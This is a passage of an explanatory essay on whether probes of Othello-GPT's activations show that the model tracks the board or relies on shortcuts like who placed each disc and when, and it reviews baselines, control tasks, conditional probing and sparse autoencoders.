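# Can probes tell world-state tracking from heuristic shortcuts in models that read board games?

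## What does it mean to read a board from a model that has seen only moves?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, without pictures of the board, the rules, or any record of which discs changed colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* to find out whether such a network would still form a description of the board in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and prediction. They trained a probe, a second and much smaller program, to identify the contents of each square from those activations. Their best probe got about 98% of squares right.

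Researchers disagree about what that success shows. One interpretation is that the model tracks the state of the board, meaning that it has internal variables that follow the true position, whatever order of moves produced it. Another is that the probe may owe much of its score to simpler facts about the move list, such as who placed a disc on a square or how long ago. These facts are shortcuts, because they usually correlate with the state of the board but don't determine it. The case attracted attention because it bears on a larger debate about whether a language model that learns to predict the next word learns more than "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no model of whatever produced the text.

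### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other, and the player whose color shows on more discs at the end wins. In the notation of Li and colleagues, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, so C4 is directly below B4. Every game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first.

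A move is legal only if it outflanks at least one of the opponent's discs. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* defines outflanking as placing a disc so that a row of the opponent's discs has one of the player's own at each end. The row can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and can be a single disc. Every outflanked disc is then flipped to the player's colour. A player who cannot outflank any discs loses the turn, and the game ends when neither side can move.

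Black therefore has four possible opening moves. C5 and D6 each flip the white disc on D5, and E3 and F4 each flip the one on E4. Suppose Black plays D6. The disc on D5 is now between black discs on D4 and D6, so it turns black. White then plays C6, which turns D5 white again because it lies on the diagonal between C6 and the white disc on E4. D5 stays white even though it is still between two black discs, because a move flips only discs on lines that end at the newly placed disc. Black then plays C5, and D5 turns black again because it is between C5 and the black disc on E5. D5 has changed colour three times in three moves, but it does not appear in the move list, which is D6, C6, C5.

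Whether a square holds a disc is much easier to work out from the list of moves than the disc's colour. A square is occupied if either player has moved there or if it is one of the four in the centre. Working out the colour requires tracking flips, and each flip depends on the colours along a whole line at that moment, which depend on earlier flips, back to the opening. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that one move can recolour discs far away from it.

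### The model and its training

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes a sentence as a sequence of words. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The centre squares need no tokens because nobody plays there. The input doesn't indicate which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4. The network has 8 layers and works with vectors of 512 numbers. Given the moves so far, it assigns each square a probability of being played next, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the move that came next in the game.

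Li and colleagues trained two versions of the model. One learned from championship games between human players. They collected about 140,000 of these games from two online sources and set aside a fifth for validation. The other version learned from 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. These games contain no strategy to imitate, so a model does best by spreading its probability over the legal moves and giving none to the rest. It has to predict which moves are legal, which depends on the board, but not which moves are good.

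The model trained on synthetic games gave its highest probability to an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 5.17% for the model trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. The two training sets differ in both size and kind, so these figures alone don't show which difference matters more.

The top prediction is also a lenient measure, since a model can rank a legal move first and still give illegal moves some probability. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sampled 1,000 complete games from the synthetic model's probabilities. About 11.5% of the games contained at least one illegal move. With 58 sampled moves per game, that is roughly 0.2% per move, which is still low but about twenty times the error rate for top predictions.

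Memorized games cannot explain the model's low error rate. To test for memorization, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data and trained a new model on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate was 0.02% on games it could not have seen in training.

The test is also weaker than it may look because an unseen game can still lead to a familiar board, as Li and colleagues concede in a footnote. The moves C5, C6, D6 produce the same position as D6, C6, C5 above, with White to move both times. Such a pair of move orders is called a transposition. The more serious problem here is that shortcuts also carry over to new games. A rough rule about which squares tend to be playable after which moves can still work when the opening is unfamiliar.

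We have some reason to expect shortcuts. A programmer would keep a board in memory and update it after each move, up to sixty times in a row. A transformer cannot loop like that. This one has eight layers in which to do the whole computation, and it processes every position in the game in parallel. Nanda finds it far from obvious how the network manages this, and thinks a set of crude heuristics would take much less computation but play much worse.

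### What a probe does

For each move in the list, the network holds one vector of 512 numbers, which begins as an encoding of the move's token. Each layer then updates the vector in two steps. Attention adds information from the vectors of earlier moves, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) processes the result and adds its output. In symbols, the layer replaces *x* with *x′* = *x* + attention(*x*), and then *x′* with *x′* + MLP(*x′*). This running sum is called the residual stream. After six layers, the vector at the twentieth move may contain anything those layers can compute from the first twenty moves.

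To train a probe, researchers freeze the model, run games through it, and record the residual stream after a given layer. They pair each recorded vector *x* with the true contents of each square, and the probe learns to predict the contents from the vector. For each square, a linear probe computes softmax(*Wx*), where *W* has one row of weights each for black, white and empty, and softmax turns the three weighted sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe computes softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This allows the probe to combine facts in ways that no weighted sum can, such as "one or the other but not both".

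In the synthetic model, the best of Li and colleagues' linear probes at any layer had an error rate of 20.4%, which is poor. Just over half the squares in their data were empty, so a guesser who knew which squares held discs and tossed a coin for the colour of each would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The nonlinear probes did far better, with an error rate that fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. In the championship model, the best linear and nonlinear probes had error rates of 23.6% and 9.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

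A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself, in which case its accuracy would not show that the model had computed the board. Nanda raised this concern about the early Othello results, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same caution about them. The probes had only two layers, which is not much for computing an Othello board, and they did much worse on an untrained network, so they are unlikely to have computed the whole board themselves. But they might well have computed part of it.

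### Mine and theirs

While looking at individual neurons, Nanda noticed some that fired on every other move. One of them seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another when Black was to move, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped when White was to move. He concluded that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

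In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe and changed only the labels it had to predict, from black, white and empty (the absolute encoding) to mine, yours and empty (the relative encoding). Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own network with the same design and found nearly the same accuracies for the two encodings.

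| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black / white / empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Nonlinear | black / white / empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | – |
| Linear | mine / theirs / empty | – | 99.6% | 99.5% |

*Share of squares that each probe classifies correctly, at its best layer, for models trained on synthetic games.*

A linear probe fails on the old black and white labels because they depend on the product of two variables. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *s* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when *m* × *s* = +1 and white when the product is −1. Even a probe that can read both *m* and *s* from the activations cannot get their product from a weighted sum, because any weight on *m* that helps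 on Black's turns hurts equally on White's. Nanda had first trained separate probes for the two players' turns and found that each was nearly the negative of the other. He guesses that the nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues had learned to combine *m* and *s*, which needs only an exclusive-or operation (one or the other but not both).

The relative encoding suits a model that has to predict both players' moves. If the colour of every disc and the player to move are both swapped, the legal moves stay the same. A network that stores "mine" and "theirs" can therefore use one set of conditions for legality on every turn, whereas one that stores black and white would need two sets, or a switch between them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, call this view of the board egocentric. Studies usually assume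 that Black moves on odd turns and White on even ones. This is sometimes wrong, because a player without a legal move has to pass and the move lists do not mark passes. Cao and colleagues therefore replay each game to find out whose turn it is.

Nanda and colleagues take from this a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", because probing for black and white, the obvious labels to a human observer, made a readily available board look almost unreadable. A low probe score can therefore mean that the researcher probed for the wrong variable. When a weighted sum is enough to get a high score, it is much harder to argue that the probe itself computes the board. But the score could still come from shortcuts, since a linear probe is good at adding up many simple facts about the moves.

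### Four questions about a readable board

Someone who asks whether the board in Othello-GPT is "genuine" could mean any of four things:

- Do the activations carry more about the board than a shortcut would supply?
- Does the model use that information when it predicts a move?
- Does it compute the board by a general rule, or by many local ones?
- Is its behaviour consistent when different move orders lead to the same position?

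A yes to one of these does not imply a yes to another.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a predictor that had only a record of which player placed each disc and ignored all flips. It classified 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, compared with 74% for the linear probe. The probe's low score on these labels is therefore no evidence that the activations encode anything beyond placement. When the labels were mine, theirs or empty, the same kind of record reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, so the activations must contain a good deal of information about flips. This shows only that the information is present.

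A network can contain such information without using it. Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT, down to a single layer. The smallest picked a legal move about 95% of the time, and a linear probe read the board from the one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the full-sized, eight-layer model, where accuracy is close to 91%. Yet when they altered the activations so that the probe read a different board, the one-layer model's predictions did not change to match. The eight-layer model's predictions do change to match after edits of this kind. Even so, that model may not rely only on the board, since Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves are often readable at an earlier layer than the correct board. A successful edit shows that the model uses whatever the probe found, but that might still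 be partly a shortcut.

Even a model that holds the true board and relies on it must somehow compute that board from the moves. It could follow the rulebook, using the same procedure everywhere on the board. From the new disc, it would look in each of the eight directions and turn over the opponent's discs up to the next disc of the mover's own. Or it could combine the outputs of many local rules, each tied to particular squares and right only some of the time. Nanda describes a neuron that looks like one of these rules. It seems to respond when a certain edge square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the mover's own. The neuron alone is weak evidence for local rules, because a network that implemented the general procedure might also need separate detectors for separate squares. And if the local rules cover ordinary games well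 enough, both kinds of model will get the same probe scores and predict the same legal moves.

One can test whether a model is consistent across move orders from its outputs alone. White faces the same position after D6, C6, C5 as after C5, C6, D6, so a model that tracks the board should predict the same replies. Cao and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which the championship model fails such tests. It predicts a next move after one opening but does not predict it after another that leads to the same board. The synthetic model does not have this fault. Cao and colleagues conclude that legality and board decoding "can both be near-perfect" in a model that has probably memorized statistics of its training games. The championship model is a weaker example than that suggests, because 5.17% of its top predictions are illegal and the best probe of Li and colleagues got 9.4%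 of squares wrong. Still, a probe can read most of the board from this model, even though the model does not treat the same board as the same state.

Passing the consistency test would not prove that a model tracks the board. A predictor that gives every empty square the same probability would pass, because two move orders that reach the same board leave the same squares empty, but it would carry no information about the colour of any disc.

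## How much of the board can be guessed from recency and other simple facts about the moves?

In a game that opens C5, C4, C3, Black's move to C5 turns the disc on D5 black. White replies on C4 and turns D4 white, because D4 is now between C4 and the white disc on E4. Black then plays C3, which turns two discs black: D4, on the diagonal between C3 and E5, and C4, between C3 and C5. Anyone who guesses a disc's colour from who played on its square will now get C4 wrong, because White played there but the disc is black.

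The same guess, which amounts to assuming that no disc ever flips, does well on the rest of the board. After these three moves, it is wrong about C4 and about D5, which began white and is now black. It is right about the other five discs and all 57 empty squares, or 62 of 64 squares (97%). On the discs alone, it is right about five of seven (71%).

Ignoring flips works so often because of the rules of the game. The disc placed last always has the colour of the player who placed it, since nobody has had a chance to flip it. An older disc changes colour only if a later move traps it. Nobody can trap a disc in a corner, because no line has squares on both sides of it, and any other disc on the edge can be trapped only along that edge. A second flip also restores a disc's original colour. If White continues the game above with B4, that move traps C4 and D4 between B4 and E4 and turns both white.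 C4 then has its original colour again, so the guess about it happens to be right.

The guess that a disc still has its starting colour gets less reliable the longer the disc has been on the board. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes Othello as highly volatile, because one move can flip many discs. A record of how long ago each square was played therefore helps in judging how far to trust the disc's starting colour.

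### What the empty squares contribute

An empty square counts as much as a disc in overall accuracy, although it is far easier to get right. Li and colleagues note that occupancy is a linear function of the list of moves, so even a linear probe could read it straight from the input. When Nanda and colleagues used their Othello-GPT probe only to tell empty squares from occupied ones, it was 76.8% accurate on the vectors that enter the first layer and 98.9% accurate after that layer's attention step.

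After *t* moves the board holds *t* + 4 discs. Averaged over the positions of a 60-move game, about 46% of squares are empty, so always answering "empty" scores 46%. Knowing which squares are occupied and guessing each disc's colour at random scores about 73%. Knowledge of the colours can add at most the remaining 27 points.

These baselines depend on which positions a study samples. Li and colleagues give the constant guess of "empty" an error rate of 47% in a footnote, but their main text gives 52.95% for the same guess. The two figures agree only if the second is an accuracy. If so, the coin-tosser would have scored about 76.5% on their data, roughly three points below their best linear probe on black, white and empty. Garg's linear probe on the same labels reached 74.5%, one or two points above the coin-tosser for a typical mix of positions. The two probes therefore differ less in their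 margins over the coin-tosser than in their accuracies.

### Three summaries without flips

Garg, an independent researcher and the sole author of an October 2026 preprint, measured how accurate such guesses can be. The preprint uses the synthetic model of Li and colleagues and 1,000 games of random legal moves, on which the model's top prediction is legal 99.94% of the time. Sampling eight random positions from each game, with 64 squares per position, gives 512,000 squares to classify. Garg used 60% of the games to fit predictors, 20% to choose among them and 20% for the final test.

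The predictors have no access to the model's activations. For each square they receive one of three summaries of the moves, and each summary includes everything in the one before it:

- **Position:** where the square is, and how many moves the players have made.
- **Recency:** whether the square was among the last four moves, which player took it, and how far it is from the latest move.
- **Placement:** whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did, and how many moves ago.

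For each summary, Garg tried linear models, a small neural network and gradient-boosted trees (a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it), and kept whichever did best on the selection games. This was nearly always the trees. They can learn, for instance, to give more weight to the original colour of a corner disc than to that of an old disc near the centre. The scores are therefore at least as high as the bare rule "whoever played here last" would achieve.

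| Summary | All squares | Discs only | All squares, linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| Recency | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Placement | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.76 / 0.80 |

*Accuracy of predictors that never simulate a flip. In each pair, the first figure is for black/white/empty and the second for mine/theirs/empty.*

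Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues supports the figure for position. Always guessing each square's most common content at each move number, based on 60,000 training games, was 61.8% accurate. On occupied squares alone, the position summary does worse than a coin toss because it doesn't show which squares are occupied, so the predictor often guesses that they are empty.

Adding recency raises the overall score by four points and the score on discs by seven or eight, which is about as much as one could expect. An average position has between 34 and 35 discs, so the last four moves account for roughly one disc in nine. If a predictor's accuracy on those discs rose from 39% to 100%, with no change on the others, its score on discs would rise by about seven points.

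The placement summary brings the largest gain, raising accuracy across all squares from 0.66 to about 0.80, but only about half of that gain concerns colour. The summary shows which squares are occupied, and knowing that while guessing each disc's colour at random would already give 0.73. Knowing who placed each disc, and when, adds the other seven or eight percentage points by raising accuracy on the occupied squares from 50% to about 65%. How much of the gain from placement comes from recency is unclear, because the summary adds the player and the exact age of each move together.

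### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg judges probes against these scores. The floor is the best score possible from a declared set of simple facts, here one of the three summaries, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, the range in which a probe can show that the activations hold more than the simple facts.

For a numerical target *T*, such as a latitude, Garg defines both in terms of explained variance. If *O* stands for the simple facts and *I* for the full input, then

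floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*)

Var(*T* | *O*) is the uncertainty about *T* that remains once the simple facts are known, and E averages it over the data. For a categorical target, such as the contents of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance. The ceiling in Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

The floor is the score a probe has to beat before its accuracy is evidence of anything beyond the simple facts, though a probe can score below it. How far a probe can rise above the floor depends on the position. After C5, C4, C3, the flip-free guess is wrong on only two of the 64 squares, so even a perfect probe could hardly improve on it.

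The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applies the same formula to other published probes, including some that read locations from place names. The formula gives (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.93 for the linear probe with relative labels and the placement floor. Garg reports 0.92 because the published value was calculated from unrounded scores.

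| Probe | Accuracy | *U* above position | *U* above recency | *U* above placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.745 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.892 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 0.986 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

*Share of the headroom that each probe recovers, as published by Garg.*

Rounding the floor changes *U* more when the headroom is small. With a floor of 0.80, the two probes on black and white score −0.275 and 0.46 instead of the published −0.30 and 0.45, which a floor of 0.804 reproduces. An uncertainty of half a percentage point in the floor can therefore move *U* by several hundredths.

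When the ceiling is 1, *U* has a simple interpretation. Let *g* be the share of squares where the flip-free predictor is wrong and the probe is right, and *l* the share where the predictor is right and the probe is wrong. The probe's accuracy exceeds the floor by *g* − *l*, and the predictor's mistakes make up 1 − floor of all squares. So

*U* = (*g* − *l*) / (1 − floor) ≤ *g* / (1 − floor)

The right-hand side is the fraction of the predictor's mistakes that the probe gets right. *U* is the smallest value this fraction can have, and it equals the fraction only if the probe is right wherever the predictor is right.

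Out of 1,000 squares, for example, the placement predictor with relative labels gets 810 right and 190 wrong, while the linear probe gets 986 right. The probe must therefore be right on at least 176 of those 190 mistakes. It could be right on all 190 if it also missed 14 squares that the predictor had right. (The bound is very slightly inexact for Garg's figures, because the probes skip the final position of each game and the predictors do not.)

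The placement summary identifies every empty square, so nearly all of its mistakes are discs given the wrong colour. The colour of these discs cannot be guessed from who placed them and when, but the linear probe with relative labels gets at least nine in ten of them right.

On black and white, the same reasoning gives at least 45% for the nonlinear probe. For the linear probe, the lower bound is negative, so it is uninformative, since a fraction can't be below zero. A negative *U* means only that the probe loses more squares than it gains, so it could still be right on many of the squares where the placement summary is misleading.

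To test whether the activations add anything to the placement summary, Garg trained a linear probe on both together. With black and white labels, the probe scored 0.767, compared with 0.768 for the summary alone, so the activations contained nothing a linear probe could use to improve on placement. With relative labels, adding the activations raised the score from 0.808 to 0.989.

The same analysis also shows that *U* rises from −0.30 to −0.07 when the linear probe is compared with a linear floor. The −0.30 uses a floor set by decision trees, which can combine facts in ways that a weighted sum cannot. The placement summary records players as mover and opponent, and neither a linear predictor nor a linear probe can convert that into black and white. This is probably why the linear floor for black and white is only 0.762. Even against this lower floor, the linear probe does no better than placement.

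### How far to trust the figures

Garg trained each square's probe on about 4,700 positions and therefore treats the probe scores as lower bounds. The single predictor used for the floor was trained on all 64 squares, which gave it about 64 times as many examples as each probe.

More training data would change some of the results, but not the low score of linear probes with black and white labels. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for their linear probes, which stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples. They got 75.0% with black and white labels, almost the same as Garg's 74.5%, so a shortage of data does not explain the low score. Their score with relative labels was about one point higher than Garg's. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports 99.4% for a linear probe trained on 50,000 games, presumably with relative labels, since no linear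 probe with black and white labels has come close to that.

The small training set matters most for the nonlinear probe on black and white. Garg's version scored 89.2%, while the one in the comparison by Nanda and colleagues scored 98.7%. With Garg's placement floor, 98.7% gives a *U* of about 0.93 instead of 0.45. This figure is rough because the two scores come from different test games, but it suggests that Garg's 0.45 mostly reflects the probe's small training set. The 0.45 is therefore not good evidence that half of what a nonlinear probe reads is placement. With enough data, a nonlinear probe seems to recover the information about flips about as well with black and white labels as with relative ones.

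All of these floors come from games of random legal moves. Garg did not measure a floor for the model trained on championship games. Human players choose their squares deliberately, so the placement summary could predict colour better or worse in those games.

The floor also depends on which facts count as simple. Each predictor uses a summary of only one square at a time. If its input included who played every square and how many moves ago, it would have the complete list of moves, which determines the board exactly. Many floors are possible between these extremes, and the placement floor is near the weak end. It includes no information about who placed the neighbouring discs, although those discs do the trapping.

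A stronger baseline would approximate flips. Whenever a player places a disc, it could give each neighbouring disc the mover's colour if the next disc in the same line was placed by the mover or started the game in the mover's colour. This rule looks at most two squares away and ignores the farther disc's current colour. After C5, C4, C3 it gets all 64 squares right, including C4. It fails one move later, when White plays B4. D4, the disc beyond C4, started out black, so the rule flips nothing, while in the real game both C4 and D4 turn white.

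Garg did not run a floor of this kind, and acknowledges that one would be higher and would lower *U*. It is the most demanding comparison because it represents the most plausible alternative to tracking the board. Othello-GPT presumably takes some account of flips, since its top prediction is almost always legal, but it may estimate them with many rough rules that usually work. Cao and colleagues describe research that found local flip rules inside the model. The activations of a network that worked this way would also hold a lot of information about flips, so a probe on them could easily beat the placement floor.

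How far approximate rules would raise the floor is unknown, but the share of the headroom that the linear probe recovers depends heavily on it. If the rules got 95% of squares right, the probe's 98.6% accuracy would recover 72% of the headroom instead of 92%. If they got 98% right, it would recover 30%. If they got 98.6% right, it would recover none, and we could not use the probe's accuracy to tell a model that tracks the board from one that applies rough rules.

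## How can one test whether a probe is reading a shortcut?

A probe can get most squares right even if the model does not track the board. This can happen in at least three ways, and each needs its own control:

- The probe may compute the answer itself. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on an untrained network or on random labels.
- The input may already give the answer away, as a record of who played where does for about 80% of squares. The control is to give the probe such simple facts and see whether the activations improve on them.
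- The labels may impose a category that the model does not have, as black and white did for Othello-GPT. One can change the labels, or look for structure in the activations without using any.

### The same probe on an untrained network

Li and colleagues also trained their probes on a copy of Othello-GPT whose weights still had their random starting values.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
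|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

*Error rates for black/white/empty labels, from the best to the worst of the eight layers.*

The probes on the untrained network do much better than a constant guess of "empty", which is wrong about 47% of the time. Li and colleagues do not find this surprising, since random weights scramble the moves without erasing them. Each move still has its own vector, and attention mixes in the vectors of earlier moves, so a weighted sum can often detect whether C4 has been played. When they plotted the probes' weights, they found a jumbled version of the board's grid even for the untrained network. But these probes do slightly worse than someone who knows which squares are occupied and tosses a coin for the colour of each.

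The untrained baseline makes it very unlikely that the nonlinear probe computes the board by itself. Switching from a linear to a nonlinear probe lowers the best error rate on the untrained network by only about one percentage point, compared with almost 19 points on the synthetic model. Training must therefore have changed the activations in a way that makes the board much easier to read.

A probe that does better on a trained network than on an untrained one could still be reading a shortcut. It would also do better if the network had learned only who played where, and nothing about flips. Garg's placement predictor does roughly as well as the best linear probe on the synthetic model, so placement could account for the whole six-point advantage that training gives that probe. Placement cannot account for an error rate of 1.7%, but approximate rules about flips might, and an untrained network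 would not have those either.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one by probe accuracy alone can also understate what the trained network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 96.6% of words right from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Hewitt and Liang use random labels to argue that the two probes reach similar scores in different ways.

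### Random labels

In the control task of Hewitt and Liang, every distinct word gets a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. The tags follow no pattern, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The measure they propose is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network can memorise almost any labelling, so its high accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

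The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, while the second layer contained something more general about grammar.

Other researchers dispute what the random labels measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, would make it the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions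 the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe. A probe that memorises takes more bits to transmit, so this measure penalises memorising without any tuning of the probe's size.

But a probe that reads a shortcut can pass all these tests. High selectivity does not show that the activations encode the target if the target has a simple correlate, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that they "genuinely" do. For example, a linear probe that reads who placed each disc, but not whether the disc was later flipped, would have high selectivity because it has little capacity to memorise random labels and still predicts the real board fairly well.

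A better control for recency would keep the shortcut intact and remove every other signal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for a different shortcut. Its probes take activation vectors from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and predict which ones will recover the right answer when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. Position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, so a probe that reads only position should score equally well on both. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels.

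The same idea would work in Othello. One could collect positions at move 20 in which White placed the disc on D3 six moves earlier. The disc will be white in some of these positions and black in others. One could then shuffle the colour labels within this group, do the same for every other combination of square, player and age, and retrain the probe. Any accuracy the probe loses on new games must have come from information beyond the square, the player and the disc's age.

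### What the activations add to the simple facts

Researchers often take a probe's score on the activations and subtract the score of a probe on a simpler baseline. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead. Suppose a layer of a language model represents a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on the layer would score worse than a probe on the word alone, even though the layer contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

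An Othello network could produce the same result if it stored whether each disc's current colour differed from its original one, but not who had placed the disc. Its activations alone would be of little use for predicting colours, but they would determine every colour when combined with a record of who placed each disc.

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

gain = Perf([*B*; *x*]) − Perf([*B*; **0**])

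*B* stands for the simple facts, *x* for the activations, and [*B*; *x*] for the two joined into one input. The second probe receives zeros in place of the activations so that both probes have the same shape. Perf is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. The score now measures what the activations add to *B*, without penalizing them for lacking information that *B* already supplies.

If performance is the average log-probability that a probe gives to the correct label *Y*, the gain estimates

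*I*<sub>V</sub>(*x* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *B*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *B*, *x*)

V is the set of probes the researcher allows, such as all linear probes. *H*<sub>V</sub> is the uncertainty that remains after the best probe in V makes its prediction, so the gain is how much access to *x* reduces that uncertainty.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but is much harder to use. Likewise, any activations that preserve the list of Othello moves contain everything about the board, and an unrestricted probe could recover it. Only a limited probe can show whether the network has already done some of the computation needed to work out the board from the moves.

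In the language model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues added the word vectors to both probes and found that only the information already available from those vectors faded.

Garg's test described above, which combines Othello-GPT's activations with the placement summary, is a conditional probe. Garg also divides the gain by the headroom, which gives 0.94 with relative labels and 0.02 with black and white ones. This matters because a gain can shrink when there is less left to gain. In Garg's experiments with transformers that pool the results of simulated studies, a change in the data cut the gain in explained variance from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the network recovered about 95% of it both times. Comparing early and late Othello positions raises the same problem, because few discs have flipped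 early in the game.

A gain of zero is harder to interpret than a large one. In the imaginary network that stores only whether each disc has changed colour, that fact and who placed the disc together determine its colour. But a linear probe cannot multiply the two, so it would find no gain. The black and white result has a similar explanation, since the same network gives a large gain once the labels are relative. It is therefore worth also running the test with a nonlinear probe and with more than one set of labels.

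### Looking for the board without labels

Before anyone had found the relative encoding, researchers disagreed about what the nonlinear probe was reading. Nanda recounts that Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, predicted that the probe was computing black and white from simpler linear variables. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Olah was right, but Nanda found the labels that settled the question by inspecting individual neurons. A method that did not depend on guessing the right labels would be useful.

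One candidate is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a list of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any given input. It trains only on the activations, and researchers compare its features with the board afterwards. If some of the features matched "mine on D3" or "empty on F6", it would be hard to argue that the researchers had imposed those categories.

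An early experiment of this kind found very few such features. It used a newly trained Othello network and an autoencoder with 1,024 features. Linear probes detected 180 of the 192 combinations of a square and its contents (64 squares, each mine, theirs or empty) with an AUROC above 0.9. This means that if we pick one case where the fact is true and one where it is false at random, the probe gives the true case a higher value more than 90% of the time. Only 9 of the 180 had a matching feature in the autoencoder, and all nine were about whether a square was empty. The best feature for a disc's owner had an AUROC of 0.86, and it was for a corner, where discs never flip.

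The autoencoder had therefore found only board facts that are available without simulating any flips. Changes to its design and a search of earlier layers raised the count from 9 to 33. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* cites the 33 but tests instead whether the features together are enough to rebuild the whole board. This test seems fairer because a network can represent the board without devoting one feature to each square.

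The low count is weak evidence that the activations do not represent the board. The sparsity penalty favours using few features at once, and a feature for a common run of discs, or for a legal move, can replace several features for single squares. The network was also much worse than the original Othello-GPT, making illegal moves about 5% of the time, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since another group saw very similar results with the original model. Linear probes had already found directions for nearly every square in the same activations, so the experiment mainly shows that this kind of autoencoder can miss them.

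*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to autoencoders. It reports using them to find fixed properties, such as the board's edges, in early layers and changes to the discs in deeper ones. It describes autoencoders as more robust than linear probes, which it says mainly detect whatever is useful for classification.

Another approach is to compare models with each other. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, list spurious correlations among the weaknesses of probes. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The mapped activations matched closely, which they regard as stronger evidence than probe scores that the models had learned to represent the board. This method avoids imposing labels, but it is not a good test for shortcuts, because models trained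 on the same games could easily learn the same shortcuts, and those would match just as well.

### A test for recency

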